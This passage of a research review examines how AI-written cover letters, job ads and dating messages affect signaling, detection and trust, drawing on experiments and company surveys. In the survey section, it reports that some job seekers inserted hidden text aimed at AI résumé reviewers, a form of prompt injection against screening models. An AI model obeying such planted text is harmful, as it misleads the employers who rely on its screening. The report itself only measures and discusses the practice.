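Readers were not clearly more certain about these writers, however, so the improvement appears in only one of the two main measures. ChatGPT also raised the quality of their pitches less than for writers from English-speaking countries, which the model doesn't predict. Among non-native speakers, more accurate judgments help experts whose English had hidden their knowledge but hurt beginners whom readers had mistaken for experts.

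In the résumé experiment, the grammar checker removed more errors for people outside the main English-speaking countries, but it didn't close the hiring gap. Their chance of finding work rose by 8.4%, compared with 7.4% for people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, a difference well within the margin of error. Employers were already about twice as likely to hire people from the English-speaking countries, and the similar percentage gains left that ratio almost unchanged. Spelling mistakes were therefore probably a small part of the disadvantage.

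### When employers let AI write

In the experiment on job advertisements, applicants are the ones trying to work out how serious an employer is. Employers in one group could type a sentence or two and receive an AI draft, and about 75% of the group's advertisements started from one. One employer asked for a spreadsheet showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The draft repeated the request and added that candidates should have research skills, attention to detail and time management skills.

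Employers posted more jobs but made no more matches. Wiles and Horton estimate that the resulting losses per advertisement were six times the employers' savings in writing time. Writing an advertisement used to take enough effort to put off an employer who was only curious. Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that sites could charge employers 10 cents or a dollar to use the AI tool, which would restore some of that deterrent.

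This is the clearest experimental evidence that writing that takes little effort can hide a lack of interest. The experiments with applicants measured expertise, quality and hiring, but none directly tested whether an employer could still tell who wanted the job.

### When software reads first

Many employers use software to sort applications before a person reads them. If that software scores AI-written text higher, applicants may have to use AI even if no human reader cares how they wrote their letters.

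In a small test, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters on the same criteria the recruiters used. ChatGPT consistently gave higher scores to the letters it had helped write, although it wasn't told which ones they were. The researchers treat this as a bias and argue that it is a concern as more employers adopt automated screening.

Higher scores alone don't prove that ChatGPT scored those letters above their quality, because the human recruiters also graded them somewhat higher. A stricter test would compare two versions of the same applicant's letter that contain the same facts. The study also used only one chatbot to grade 137 letters, and commercial screening software may work differently, for example by checking only for particular qualifications and ignoring writing style.

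Even a modest bias could matter, though. Suppose software passes the top 20% of a large pile of applications to a recruiter and adds 0.3 standard deviations to the score of any letter written with AI. If scores otherwise follow a bell curve and AI has no other effect, an average applicant's chance of getting through depends on how many of the others use AI.

| What the other applicants do | Chance with AI | Chance without AI |
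|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 29% | 20% |
| Half use AI | 24% | 16% |
| Everyone uses AI | 20% | 13% |

In every row, an applicant does better by using AI, but if everyone uses it, each has the same 20% chance as when nobody did. If using AI has even a small drawback for applicants, this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier contest in which the employer preferred polished text.

The recruiter may not notice any of this. She might prefer unaided letters, like some of the recruiters in the Tilburg experiment, but she sees only the letters that get through. Asking applicants to write for themselves would then hurt anyone who obeyed. The employer would have to change the software, for example by having it extract facts from each application instead of grading the prose. If each program favors its own style over that of other chatbots, applicants might also try to guess which one the employer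 uses.

### What happens when rivals have AI too

None of these experiments randomly varied how many of an applicant's rivals could use AI, so none directly tests whether competition compels applicants to use it. To test this, a researcher could give AI to a tenth of the applicants for some jobs and nine tenths for others. If the applicants without AI did worse in the second group of jobs, that would show that rivals' access to AI hurts applicants who go without it. The researcher could also tell applicants how many of their rivals had AI and see whether this made them more likely to use it.

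The résumé experiment comes closest to measuring what one person gains from help, but it doesn't show what would happen if everybody had it. Some jobs that went to people with the grammar checker might otherwise have gone to people without it. If so, giving it to everyone would raise total hiring by less than 8%, or perhaps not at all. Wiles and colleagues expect this effect to be small because the newcomers in the experiment competed with many established workers. But those established workers may have lost some of the jobs instead.

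Readers in these experiments also had little chance to learn from experience. Cowgill and colleagues' readers judged eight pitches and never worked with the people who wrote them, so they couldn't see how the writers performed and adjust their trust in the text, the way employers do in Spence's theory. That adjustment could take years, and it could change both how much using AI helps applicants and how much abstaining hurts them.

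Researchers can use a model to fill some of these gaps, as Galdin and Silbert did when they simulated a market without informative proposals. Abbas Nejad and colleagues modeled a market in which the best workers normally go to the best companies and AI improves weak letters more than strong ones. They estimated that the resulting mismatches would reduce the total value of matches by up to 0.8%, with the greatest loss when about 80% of applicants used AI. The loss disappeared when everyone used it, because companies could then work out how good each letter would have been without AI.

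That recovery depends on AI changing every letter by a known rule that leaves the best letters still the best. If the size of the improvement varies in ways the reader can't see, as in Cowgill and colleagues' model, universal use may not restore the lost information.

The tools have also improved a great deal since these experiments. The students had GPT-3.5, and Cowgill and colleagues' writers used the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT. A current model can research an employer and ask an applicant why they want the job before it writes anything. It might therefore improve the motivation section, which mattered most to recruiters and which GPT-3.5 didn't clearly help with. If it did, using AI could start to win interviews, and applicants who didn't use it would be at a greater disadvantage. A convincing account of why someone wants the job would also give recruiters weaker evidence that they do.

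## Experiments on AI-written personal and dating messages

Daters can show interest credibly without writing anything. Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose?*, tested this with a South Korean dating company in the summer of 2008. The 613 participants were aged 22 to 38 and had never married, and almost all had been to college. For five days they could browse profiles and ask up to ten people for a date. The company supplied a ready-made note, so participants couldn't write their own messages, but they could attach a virtual rose to a proposal to show special interest. Most participants had two roses, while a randomly chosen fifth had eight. Recipients had four days to respond and could accept up to ten proposals.

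Recipients accepted 295 of the 1,921 proposals, or about 15%. Lee and Niederle estimate that a rose raised the chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 20%. They compared proposals to the same recipient and adjusted for differences between senders, such as age and the company's desirability score. The raw differences were smaller and could be due to chance. Men accepted 23.6% of proposals with a rose and 19.7% of those without, while women accepted 12.9% with a rose and 12.3% without.

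Senders might also have saved their roses for people who were likely to say yes anyway. Using the random allocation of roses to avoid this problem gives a similar estimate, 4.1 points, but its margin of error includes zero. The results for people with extra roses are clearer. Women with eight roses had an average of 0.71 proposals accepted, compared with 0.38 for women with two. Among men in the Seoul area with fully verified profiles, the averages were 0.83 with eight roses and 0.56 with two, though that difference is less certain.

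A rose meant something because most people had only two, even though giving one was free and took no effort. A man who gave a rose to one woman had one fewer for everybody else, so it was worthwhile only if she interested him more than most of the others did. Spence's condition therefore held, although the man gave up a chance to send that rose to someone else rather than time or effort.

Roses generally helped most when the recipient had reason to doubt the sender's interest. If the sender belonged to a more desirable group than the recipient, a rose raised the chance of acceptance by more than half. Roses made no difference to the most desirable recipients, who could take interest for granted. If roses worked only by drawing attention to a proposal, they should have worked best on these recipients, who received the most proposals.

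The company didn't tell recipients that some senders had eight roses, which probably helped those senders. If everyone had had ten roses for ten proposals, recipients would have learned very little from receiving a rose. A man who uses a chatbot to write fifty personal openers is in a similar position to a sender with eight roses. He benefits as long as women assume that a man can write only a few such messages.

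### Recognizing AI-written profiles

A man who uses a chatbot to write his openers would benefit much less if women could tell. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 participants and language models from before ChatGPT. Participants read self-descriptions of the kind people post on job, lodging and dating sites, some taken from real sites and others written by AI. In the three main experiments, they identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Paying them for correct answers about dating profiles didn't help, and neither did immediate feedback on their answers about job profiles.

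Their answers weren't random, though. Participants tended to agree with each other because they relied on the same cues, some of which were misleading.

| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers thought AI wrote it | Change in the odds that AI did write it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23% |
| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |

Participants also associated long words and unusual word pairs with AI, although these were more common in the human profiles. They associated the first person and mentions of family with human writers, but AI used both about as often. A rule that flagged a profile as AI-written if other readers had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, more often than the participants were.

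Jakesch and colleagues then selected AI profiles with the features that people associate with human writing. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Personal details are therefore poor evidence that a person wrote a message, since a sender can ask a chatbot to include them.

Tests with newer models have had mixed results, and they didn't use dating profiles. In a 2024 study cited by Scientific American, people were about 57% accurate at judging whether extracts from news articles were written by AI. In a 2025 test, judges chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time, and mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But assessors in *A genre, scoring and authorship analysis of AI-generated and human-written refusal emails* recognized 68.1% of the business emails written by ChatGPT or Gemini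 and 86% of those written by people. The AI emails were formulaic, which may have made them easier to recognize.

In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, nonsense and repetition were the most useful signs that AI had written a dating profile. Current models produce much less of either, so AI-written profiles are probably harder to recognize now.

### Actual and suspected use

If readers can't tell who used AI, using it and appearing to use it may have different effects. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, measured both effects in live conversations. They recruited 219 pairs of online workers, who were not dating, to discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. They randomly chose who could use "smart replies", short responses suggested by a Google system. Participants didn't know whether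 their partner had this option. About 14% of messages were smart replies.

People felt closer to partners who used more smart replies and rated those partners as more cooperative. Because the researchers assigned access to smart replies at random, the replies probably caused this, perhaps by making the conversation more cheerful. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and the true effect on cooperation ratings could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to nearly double it.

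Participants who more strongly suspected their partner of using smart replies felt less close to them and rated them as less cooperative, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. Suspicion was only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22). But the researchers didn't assign suspicion at random. Participants reported it after the conversation, so some may have suspected a partner because they already found them cold.

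David Roaché and Lindsey Hicks had 168 adults produce a text asking someone out, either by writing it themselves, having AI write it, or editing an AI version. Judges rated the AI messages as more effective, friendlier and more explicit than the human ones, according to Caplan (2026) in *'Hey Siri, Help Me Get a Date'*.

In this writing task, effectiveness meant how well a text conveyed that the sender wanted to spend time with the other person. It did not measure whether the recipient would believe the text, and the task did not test whether anyone got a date. In one pair of examples, the AI-written message was about getting to know the person better, while the human-written one included an offer to pay for dinner, which would be more expensive to send to many people.

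### When the reader knows

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) varied what readers knew about a message while keeping its text the same. In November 2024, 647 American adults imagined receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. The table gives the average impression on a standardized scale, where zero is the average across all participants.

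| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who learned that AI had written the email rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than those who believed Alex had written it, a very large effect. When the researchers didn't mention AI, Alex's ratings didn't fall. When they said AI might have written the email, ratings fell by 0.26 points on the scale in the table, about a fifth of the 1.33-point drop when participants knew that AI had written everything. From this ratio, Zhu and Molnar calculate that participants saw a 19% chance that AI had written the email.

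The researchers consider this naive, because 46% of participants had used a chatbot for at least one message of their own in the previous two weeks. But 19% may have been a reasonable guess in 2024, because people who use AI for some messages still write others themselves, and participants were judging whether AI had written all of this one. More surprisingly, participants apparently didn't consider AI at all until the researchers mentioned it. Molnar's account for the University of Michigan describes the same pattern in two experiments with more than 1,300 people.

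Readers with more experience may suspect AI use without being reminded of it. Zhu and Molnar's participants were least suspicious of the cover letter, at 14%, whereas the recruiters in *Labor market signals* believed that 61% of applicants used AI. Daters may be somewhere in between, since many report in surveys that they have come across AI-written messages.

Using AI and disclosing it also had opposite effects on ratings of profile pictures. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated AI-generated portraits as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. Telling them that AI had made a picture lowered its rating.

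*10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect of disclosure in a dating-themed experiment. In it, 307 people answered ten personal questions and then read a supposed perfect match's answers, all written by GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT. Whether participants believed the match was a person or an AI made no significant difference to how close they felt or to their romantic interest.

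This doesn't contradict Zhu and Molnar's result. Rachel's match on Hinge deceived her and avoided the effort of writing. Neither happens when participants know their match is an AI. Participants who believed their match was human were closer to Rachel's situation, and AI text apparently interested them about as much as it interested those who knew its source.

### Effort and sincerity

The penalty for disclosed AI use seems to depend on the kind of task. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports five experiments in which 3,649 British participants judged someone who gave a task to AI. Participants were most critical when the task was social. Collins lists love letters, apologies and wedding vows among the worst cases in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. Participants took the lack of effort to mean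 that the person cared less about the task, and they saw the result as less authentically the person's own.

If people dislike AI-written messages because the sender put in less effort, they should also dislike messages written by a human ghostwriter. *The illusion of empathy* describes an experiment in which participants rated a message's authenticity before and after learning who had written it. Among the 40 who learned that it came from AI, the average rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08. It fell almost as far, from 3.80 to 2.15, when the writer was an unknown person, but rose from 3.83 to 4.35 when the writer was a friend. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a human ghostwriter's help would have been no more welcome than AI's. A review of this research, *Human 2.0?*, likewise concludes that people object less to AI than to the sense that the sender has outsourced the effort.

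*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) proposes that people see an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If so, disclosing AI use should lower opinions of someone who sends a warm message, such as thanks or an apology, but not of someone who sends a cold one, such as a boast. If readers simply disliked people who use AI, disclosure should lower opinions of the sender in both cases.

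This explanation is close to the signaling models, in which the reader learns less from the text but has no wish to punish the writer. But some of Zhu and Molnar's participants described Alex as lazy or insincere, and they seem to have taken the use of AI itself as a bad sign about Alex. A reader could have both reactions, and the average ratings don't separate them.

The amount of help may matter too. Zhu and Molnar tested the extreme case, in which Alex sent the chatbot's text unchanged. They cite a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found apologies written with AI less sincere and were less willing to forgive. The effect was weaker when AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. But Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for AI-assisted communication as well as for text written entirely by AI. A dater who admits to using AI only for polish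 may therefore still be judged somewhat less favorably.

### What people expect of others

Whether Dan feels pressure to use a chatbot depends on what he thinks other men are doing. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed representative samples of 477 people in Britain and 765 in the United States about imagined uses of AI tools that alter someone's text, voice or appearance on video. In the American study, one group rated how likely they were to use the tools, and their average was 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Another group rated how likely other people were to use them, and their average was 71.

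Participants also thought that they would mostly avoid the tools they disapproved of and that other people would be less scrupulous. When they rated a tool 10 points more acceptable, the use they expected of themselves rose by 7.8 points, but the use they expected of others rose by only 3.4.

Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much others use these tools, but they didn't measure actual use, and participants may have understated their own. Zhu and Molnar's participants, by contrast, seemed to underestimate others' use. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, although 46% of the participants had done so within two weeks. They guessed only 34% for their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. However, people who take online surveys may use AI more than the general public, so the guess about Americans may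 not have been too low.

In the same experiment, people who used chatbots more also tended to believe that more of the population used them. This could be because people feel pressure to use chatbots when they think others do, or because they tend to assume that others behave as they do.

Daters also seem to apply different standards to sending AI agents and receiving them. In *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*, Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love about AI agents that would message matches for them. They found that 40.7% were more open to sending an agent than to receiving one, while 2.1% were more open to receiving one.

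This could give Dan a strong incentive to use AI. He may assume that all his rivals have chatbots, while a woman who reads a single message from him may not think about chatbots at all. He would then have reason to worry about his rivals' use of AI but little reason to worry that she will notice his own. But none of these experiments tested whether such worries lead people to use AI.

### From the messages to the date

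Dan is more likely to be exposed once they meet in person. Lennart Ante interviewed 45 dating-app users, 23 who had used AI for their messages and 22 who had received such messages. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the results. Users of AI said they dreaded the first date because they would have to be as witty in person as in their messages, and some connections collapsed when they couldn't be. Recipients said they felt duped.

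Some recipients had begun to test their matches by including a typo or slang to see whether the reply would copy it. Jakesch and colleagues' results suggest that these tests may be unreliable, and they could make people suspicious of anyone who writes well. Constructor University's *Love at first prompt?* warns of an "undeclared arms race" between AI writing and human detection. Ante's interviewees were real daters, unlike most of the participants in the experiments, but interviews with 45 people can't show how often first dates go wrong or whether AI was the cause.

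Zhu and Molnar's figures give a rough idea of how much exposure matters. Participants' average impression of Alex was 1.37 points lower when they knew that AI had written the email than when they knew nothing about its origin. Suppose a chatbot improves a message enough to raise the impression by 0.2 points, and that this improvement remains after exposure. The sender then benefits on average only if the chance of exposure is below about 15%. The risk may well be lower than that for an applicant whose cover letter nobody will compare with anything else. It is probably at least that high for someone who sends messages for three weeks and then meets the recipient in person.

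Nobody seems to have measured that risk among real daters. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*, say evidence on how recipients react is the scarcest kind. Scientific American reports that no study shows whether people who use AI to chat get more dates. None of the experiments described here followed AI-assisted matches to a first date. Even Lee and Niederle, who counted dates, recorded one as soon as the company had sent two people each other's phone numbers.

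A dating app could fill this gap by offering AI help to randomly chosen users and asking them and their matches about their dates a few months later. It would have to ask about second dates as well as first ones, because AI help might lead to more first dates but fewer second ones, and a study that counted only replies and first dates would make the help look successful.

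## What job seekers and daters say about using AI

Survey respondents can give reasons for using AI that marketplace records can't show, but they may not know or admit their real reasons. The job-search surveys described here also all come from companies that sell services to job seekers or employers, and such companies often benefit from the impression that AI has transformed hiring.

### How many job seekers use AI

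Some of the highest figures come from the hiring-software company Greenhouse, which surveyed 2,832 active job seekers aged 18 to 64 in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Australia and Germany. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) gives the results by country. Echo Live's *AI intensifying competition in Irish jobs market, survey finds* reports on another Greenhouse survey, apparently from 2025. ZipRecruiter's *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer* presents the job site's own survey. *The Resume Report 2026* (Kurtuy, 2026) is a survey about résumés conducted for Novoresume, which sells a résumé builder.

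| Sponsor and date | Respondents | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse, October 2026 | Active job seekers, US | Any use of AI in the search | 77% |
| Greenhouse, October 2026 | Active job seekers, Germany | Any use of AI in the search | 87% |
| ZipRecruiter, early 2026 | Job seekers | Any use of AI in the search | 58% of women, 66% of men |
| Greenhouse, apparently 2025 | Workers in Ireland | Any use of AI in the search | 73% |
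| Novoresume, 2026 | 2,000 US adults | Using AI at their last résumé update | 42.6% |

Most of these figures cover much more than AI ghostwriting. The Irish respondents used AI mainly to prepare for interviews (42%), analyze job advertisements (28%) and generate work samples (25%). Only the last is likely to involve presenting AI's work as one's own. Novoresume's question is closer to ghostwriting, but some of the adults who answered may have last updated their résumés before chatbots were common, so its figure may understate AI use among current applicants.

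Survey results also depend on who is sampled. ZipRecruiter found that 92% of job seekers with graduate degrees used AI in their search, compared with 60% of those who had only finished high school. A survey with more highly educated respondents will therefore show more AI use, which may be why Greenhouse's American figure is higher than ZipRecruiter's.

None of these surveys measures how much of their writing people leave to AI. On Freelancer.com, about 65% of workers with access to the site's writing tool tried it, but only around a quarter used it for nearly all their bids. If job seekers elsewhere behave similarly, the share who have ever used AI is well above the share of letters that AI writes.

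### Why the dating figures run from 26% to 54% and higher

The 26% figure counts people who were "using AI to enhance their dating lives". It comes from a survey of 5,001 American singles aged 18 to 98, which the dating company Match (2025) paid for and ran with the Kinsey Institute. The figure was 6% in the previous year's survey. According to Global Dating Insights' *Match Releases 13th Annual ‘Singles in America’ Study*, 43% of the AI users in that earlier survey had used AI to help create a profile. That is less than 3% of all singles.

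Arrows, a matchmaking service, surveyed 1,008 American singles in February 2026 and found that 54% had used AI for some part of dating. According to Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey*, these uses included polishing profiles, drafting messages, interpreting conversations and planning dates, so the 54% would include someone who had only once asked ChatGPT to suggest a restaurant for a date.

DatingNews reports the answers by task, apparently as shares of the people who had used AI, so multiplying them by 54% gives rough shares of all singles.

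| Task | Share of AI users | Share of all singles |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting places to go or things to do | Nearly 50% | About 27% |
| Writing a profile | 45% | About 24% |
| Keeping a conversation going | 37% | About 20% |
| Writing pick-up lines | 34% | About 18% |

The shares can't be added together because one person may have done several of these things. But they suggest that about a fifth of singles had used AI to keep a conversation going, far fewer than the 54% in the headlines.

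The Match and Arrows surveys found similar rates of AI use among the youngest adults. Match found that almost half of Gen Z singles, then aged 18 to 27, had used AI in their dating lives, and Arrows found 51%. The results differ mostly for older people. Arrows found that 48% of Gen X singles had used AI, while Match's overall figure of 26% implies much lower use in the older groups. Match's sample included people as old as 98, many of whom may not have been dating, and Arrows may have reached more people who were. AI use probably also grew in the months between the surveys.

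Match Group, the owner of Tinder and Hinge, found a still higher figure in a 2026 survey of about 1,000 American singles. Roughly 64% said that AI helps them create a stronger profile, start conversations and keep them going, according to Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help*. The survey covered only people aged 18 to 39, and the figure doesn't show how often they use AI.

Match Group is also adding AI features to its apps, so it has a reason to find that they help. *Dating apps are banking on AI to win over Gen Z* (Lake, 2025) reports less positive results from a 2025 survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, which researches companies for investors. Nearly half of the roughly 1,000 dating-app users surveyed said AI had made no real difference to how they wrote profiles or talked to matches.

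### Saving time, beating filters and feeling worn out

People have plenty of reasons to use AI that don't depend on what their rivals are doing. The simplest is to save time. In a 2026 survey of 1,001 American job seekers by the job site Monster, 68% said they spent less than half an hour tailoring a résumé for each application, according to HR Dive. Long job postings and the number of applications they had to make were among the reasons. A chatbot that speeds up the tailoring is attractive to someone in that position.

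Many applicants are also writing for software. In the Monster survey, 77% worried that a filter would reject their résumé before a person saw it. Jones (2026), in *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests*, reports similar behavior in research by the British job site CV-Library. Greenhouse found that 62% of its American respondents had tried a tactic to get past screening software. Of those, 40% (about a quarter of all the American respondents) had added skills or keywords they didn't have, and a third (about a fifth of all the American respondents) had inserted hidden text aimed at an AI reviewer.

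This pressure comes from employers, but other applicants add to it if the screening software forwards only the highest-scoring applications. An applicant may sincerely say they are trying to beat the filter when they are actually competing with other applicants trying to do the same.

Fatigue is another motive, since applicants who expect no reply have little reason to spend long on a letter. Fortune (2026) reports that applicants tired of getting no reply have started paying for tools that apply to every opening they can find. Paddy Lambros, who runs a company that makes an AI career agent, told Fortune that candidates took up AI quickly because they had felt short-changed by recruitment for years. His company profits from that feeling, but surveys suggest it is common. In Resume Genius' *Job Seeker Insights Report* (2026), 55% of 1,000 American job seekers said their top frustration was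 hearing nothing after applying, and 49% said the search was hurting their mental health.

Some applicants use AI to hide signs of their age and seniority because they fear prejudice from people as much as from software (Sandle, 2026, *Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters*). Others may use it for help with a second language, though none of the surveys here shows how many do.

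Daters mention nerves and tiredness more than competition. In the Arrows survey, 48% said AI made them feel more confident in their interactions. Mason Naung, the student who could see the use of AI for icebreakers, told the Associated Press in the ABC News story that he sometimes struggles to think of an opening line. He doesn't use a chatbot for this. Marie Lansley does, and she also likes that AI makes dating more efficient. Match found that 47% of singles felt burned out by dating, and a tool that saves effort would appeal to them whether or not other daters used it.

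### Do people use AI because their rivals do?

Tom Hyde, who runs Greenhouse's sales in Asia and the Pacific, gave the clearest statement that people adopt AI because their rivals use it. He told Human Resources Director that candidates are in a "doom loop" in which they "feel like they need to do it to stand out". Hyde talks to many employers and may well be right, but he is describing how applicants feel rather than reporting answers they gave.

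The closest survey answers are less specific. In the Irish survey, 54% said AI was making job hunting harder by raising skill standards and intensifying competition. They may have meant that rivals now send better letters, or equally that employers want people who can use AI or need fewer people. In another Greenhouse poll, covered in Human Resources Director's *Hiring is stuck in an AI doom loop*, nearly seven in ten called the job market extremely or very competitive, and about a quarter said AI in recruitment had made it harder to stand out. This poll is apparently the 2025 survey of 2,200 job seekers in the United States, Britain and Ireland described in Greenhouse's *Fighting bias, bots and burnout* (2026).

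Those answers show that many job seekers feel competition is tough and that some blame AI for it, but not that these people would use AI less if their rivals did. Someone could believe AI has intensified competition and still use it mainly to save time, or refuse to use it at all.

Researchers could measure the pressure to use AI fairly directly by asking applicants, "If no other applicant could use AI, would you still use it?" Ruth would say no, while a tired applicant who hates writing letters would say yes. Asking whether they would prefer that nobody used it would then identify the people who feel trapped. The answers would be guesses about an imaginary situation, but they would reveal more about pressure than another count of users.

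The evidence from daters is weaker still. Amanda Gesselman, who directs research on sex and relationships at Match, said AI was "giving singles an edge", but this competitive language is hers rather than daters'. CBS News' *In the cutthroat world of online dating, men use AI* is about men who alter their photographs rather than ghostwriting. Marissa, a 31-year-old in Boston, told the reporter that she routinely sees doctored pictures, including an apparently AI-generated one of a man in a suit tiling a bathroom wall. She now looks for photos made without AI. If other women do the same, an unaltered photo could become an advantage.

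### An experiment on expected competition

One experiment gives some evidence of how job seekers behave when they may expect more rivals. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, researchers randomly varied what they told 4,562 job seekers about how each had been matched with a job. Participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI had done the matching than when they said a person had done it or didn't mention the source.

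*Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023) appears to report an earlier analysis of the same experiment. The participants were students at an American university with its own site for short paid projects. Each received an email encouraging them to apply for one of eight jobs. Some emails attributed the recommendation to an AI matching algorithm, some attributed it to the employer, and others gave no source. Both attributions were true, because employers had chosen the keywords that software then searched for in students' LinkedIn profiles.

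Of the students, 8.2% clicked on the link to the job. Mentioning AI lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points compared with giving no source, while mentioning the employer made almost no difference. The jobs were real, though a click shows only that a student was interested, and not that they completed an application.

Bana and Boudreau consider three explanations for how students reacted to the mention of AI. Students may simply dislike algorithms, they may think AI makes poor matches, or they may expect more competition because software can invite far more people than an employer can. Students whose fields suited the job reacted about as much as the others did, which Bana and Boudreau take as evidence against the poor-match explanation.

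They also compared students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with the rest.

| Change in click rate, in percentage points | STEM students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| AI mentioned, compared with no source | −1.5 | −4.8 |
| Employer mentioned, compared with no source | +1.8 | −2.8 |
| AI mentioned, compared with employer mentioned | −3.4 | −2.0 |

The first row suggests that students who knew less about algorithms disliked them more. The last row, calculated from the other two, suggests the opposite. STEM students distinguished more between AI and an employer, perhaps because they realized that an employer's own list would probably be shorter. Several of these estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so neither reading is secure.

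The later paper offers more support for the role of expected competition. It reports that job seekers' responses varied in ways consistent with their forming expectations about match quality, the information the AI used and the scale of competition. These patterns were strongest among people with STEM backgrounds. Expected competition is therefore plausibly part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show how large a part.

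The researchers disclosed how the site found candidates but didn't say whether rivals were using AI to write. If the students did expect more rivals, some responded by not applying, which is different from feeling compelled to use AI. Applicants in a very crowded contest may similarly decide that polishing a letter isn't worth the effort. Expecting more rivals might push more determined applicants to use a chatbot, but this experiment didn't give students that option.

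### Do AI users get more offers and dates?

People may also feel pressure to use AI because they hear that it works for others. In ZipRecruiter's survey, 76% of frequent AI users had received at least one job offer, compared with 33% of people who avoided AI. ZipRecruiter acknowledges that it hasn't shown that AI use led to the offers, and that better-connected, more confident job seekers may be the ones who adopt AI. Education could also explain part of the gap, since graduates use AI more and may get more offers.

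Arrows found a similar gap in dating. AI users reported an average of 2.9 first dates in the past year, 107% more than the 1.4 everyone else reported. VICE's *AI Flirting or Digital Catfishing?* took this to mean the payoff "seems like it's working". Global Dating Insights also reports 50% more first dates, which doesn't fit those averages.

The whole gap could exist even if AI had no effect on how many dates anyone gets. Suppose that of 1,000 singles, 600 are looking for a partner and average 3.7 first dates a year, with or without AI. The other 400 aren't looking and have no dates. People who are looking have more occasions to try AI, so 420 of them have used it, compared with 120 of the others.

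| | Have used AI | Have not used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actively looking | 420 | 180 |
| Not looking | 120 | 280 |
| Total | 540 | 460 |
| Average first dates | 2.9 | 1.4 |

This invented example reproduces both the 54% who had used AI and the difference in dates. AI may also have had no effect on the real respondents, and a simple comparison of users and non-users can't rule that out. To measure an effect, Arrows would at least have had to compare users and non-users who were trying equally hard to meet someone.

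Arrows also tested profiles on singles who didn't know who had written them. The singles expressed interest in 36% of the AI-generated profiles and 24% of the human ones, which is better evidence that AI can help with a first impression. The result depends on which profiles the company chose, and interest in a profile may not lead to a date.

Weak comparisons can still pressure people to use AI. Dan cannot check whether AI doubles anyone's dates, but if he believes the headline, he has a reason to use a chatbot. An applicant who reads that AI users are twice as likely to get an offer is in the same position.

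### Using AI but disliking it in a match

In the Arrows survey, 58% of singles said that using AI for profiles or conversations was a form of "digital catfishing", and 54% had used AI for dating themselves. These shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of respondents must belong to both groups. The totals don't show how many people hold a double standard, because some in both groups may have used AI only to plan a date, which is consistent with objecting to AI-written messages.

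The survey of Fledge.Love users described earlier is better evidence, because the same people answered questions about both sending and receiving an AI agent. Many more preferred sending one than preferred receiving one. But those agents write messages on their own, so the answers may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot for an opening line.

When Arrows asked whether people would date someone who had used AI to write their profile, 20% said yes, 37% said no and 43% said maybe. Fifty-six percent thought an AI-written pick-up line was a bigger turn-off than bad grammar. One in five said they had stopped replying to someone because they suspected them of using AI. Some of those suspicions were probably wrong, since people are poor at recognizing AI text.

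Respondents were somewhat more forgiving when they imagined learning, after a great first date, that the other person had relied heavily on AI in their messages. Only 17% said they would end things immediately. Men were more willing than women to go on a second date, by 38% to 21%. They were also more likely to use AI for pick-up lines, by 41% to 27%. Men who send AI-written openers to women are therefore writing to the less forgiving group.

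Younger daters seem especially conflicted. Almost half of Gen Z singles in the Match survey had used AI for dating, but Bloomberg Intelligence found that Gen Z users were less comfortable than older users with letting AI draft profiles or answer messages. In the Arrows survey, 75% of Gen Z respondents said AI made dating feel more artificial.

People who dislike AI ghostwriting might use it because they feel they have to, as Ruth would, but self-interest is a simpler explanation. An AI-written message benefits the sender and puts the recipient at a disadvantage, because the recipient doesn't know who wrote it. A purely self-interested dater would want to use AI and want everyone else to avoid it, even without fear of falling behind.

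### Trying not to sound like AI

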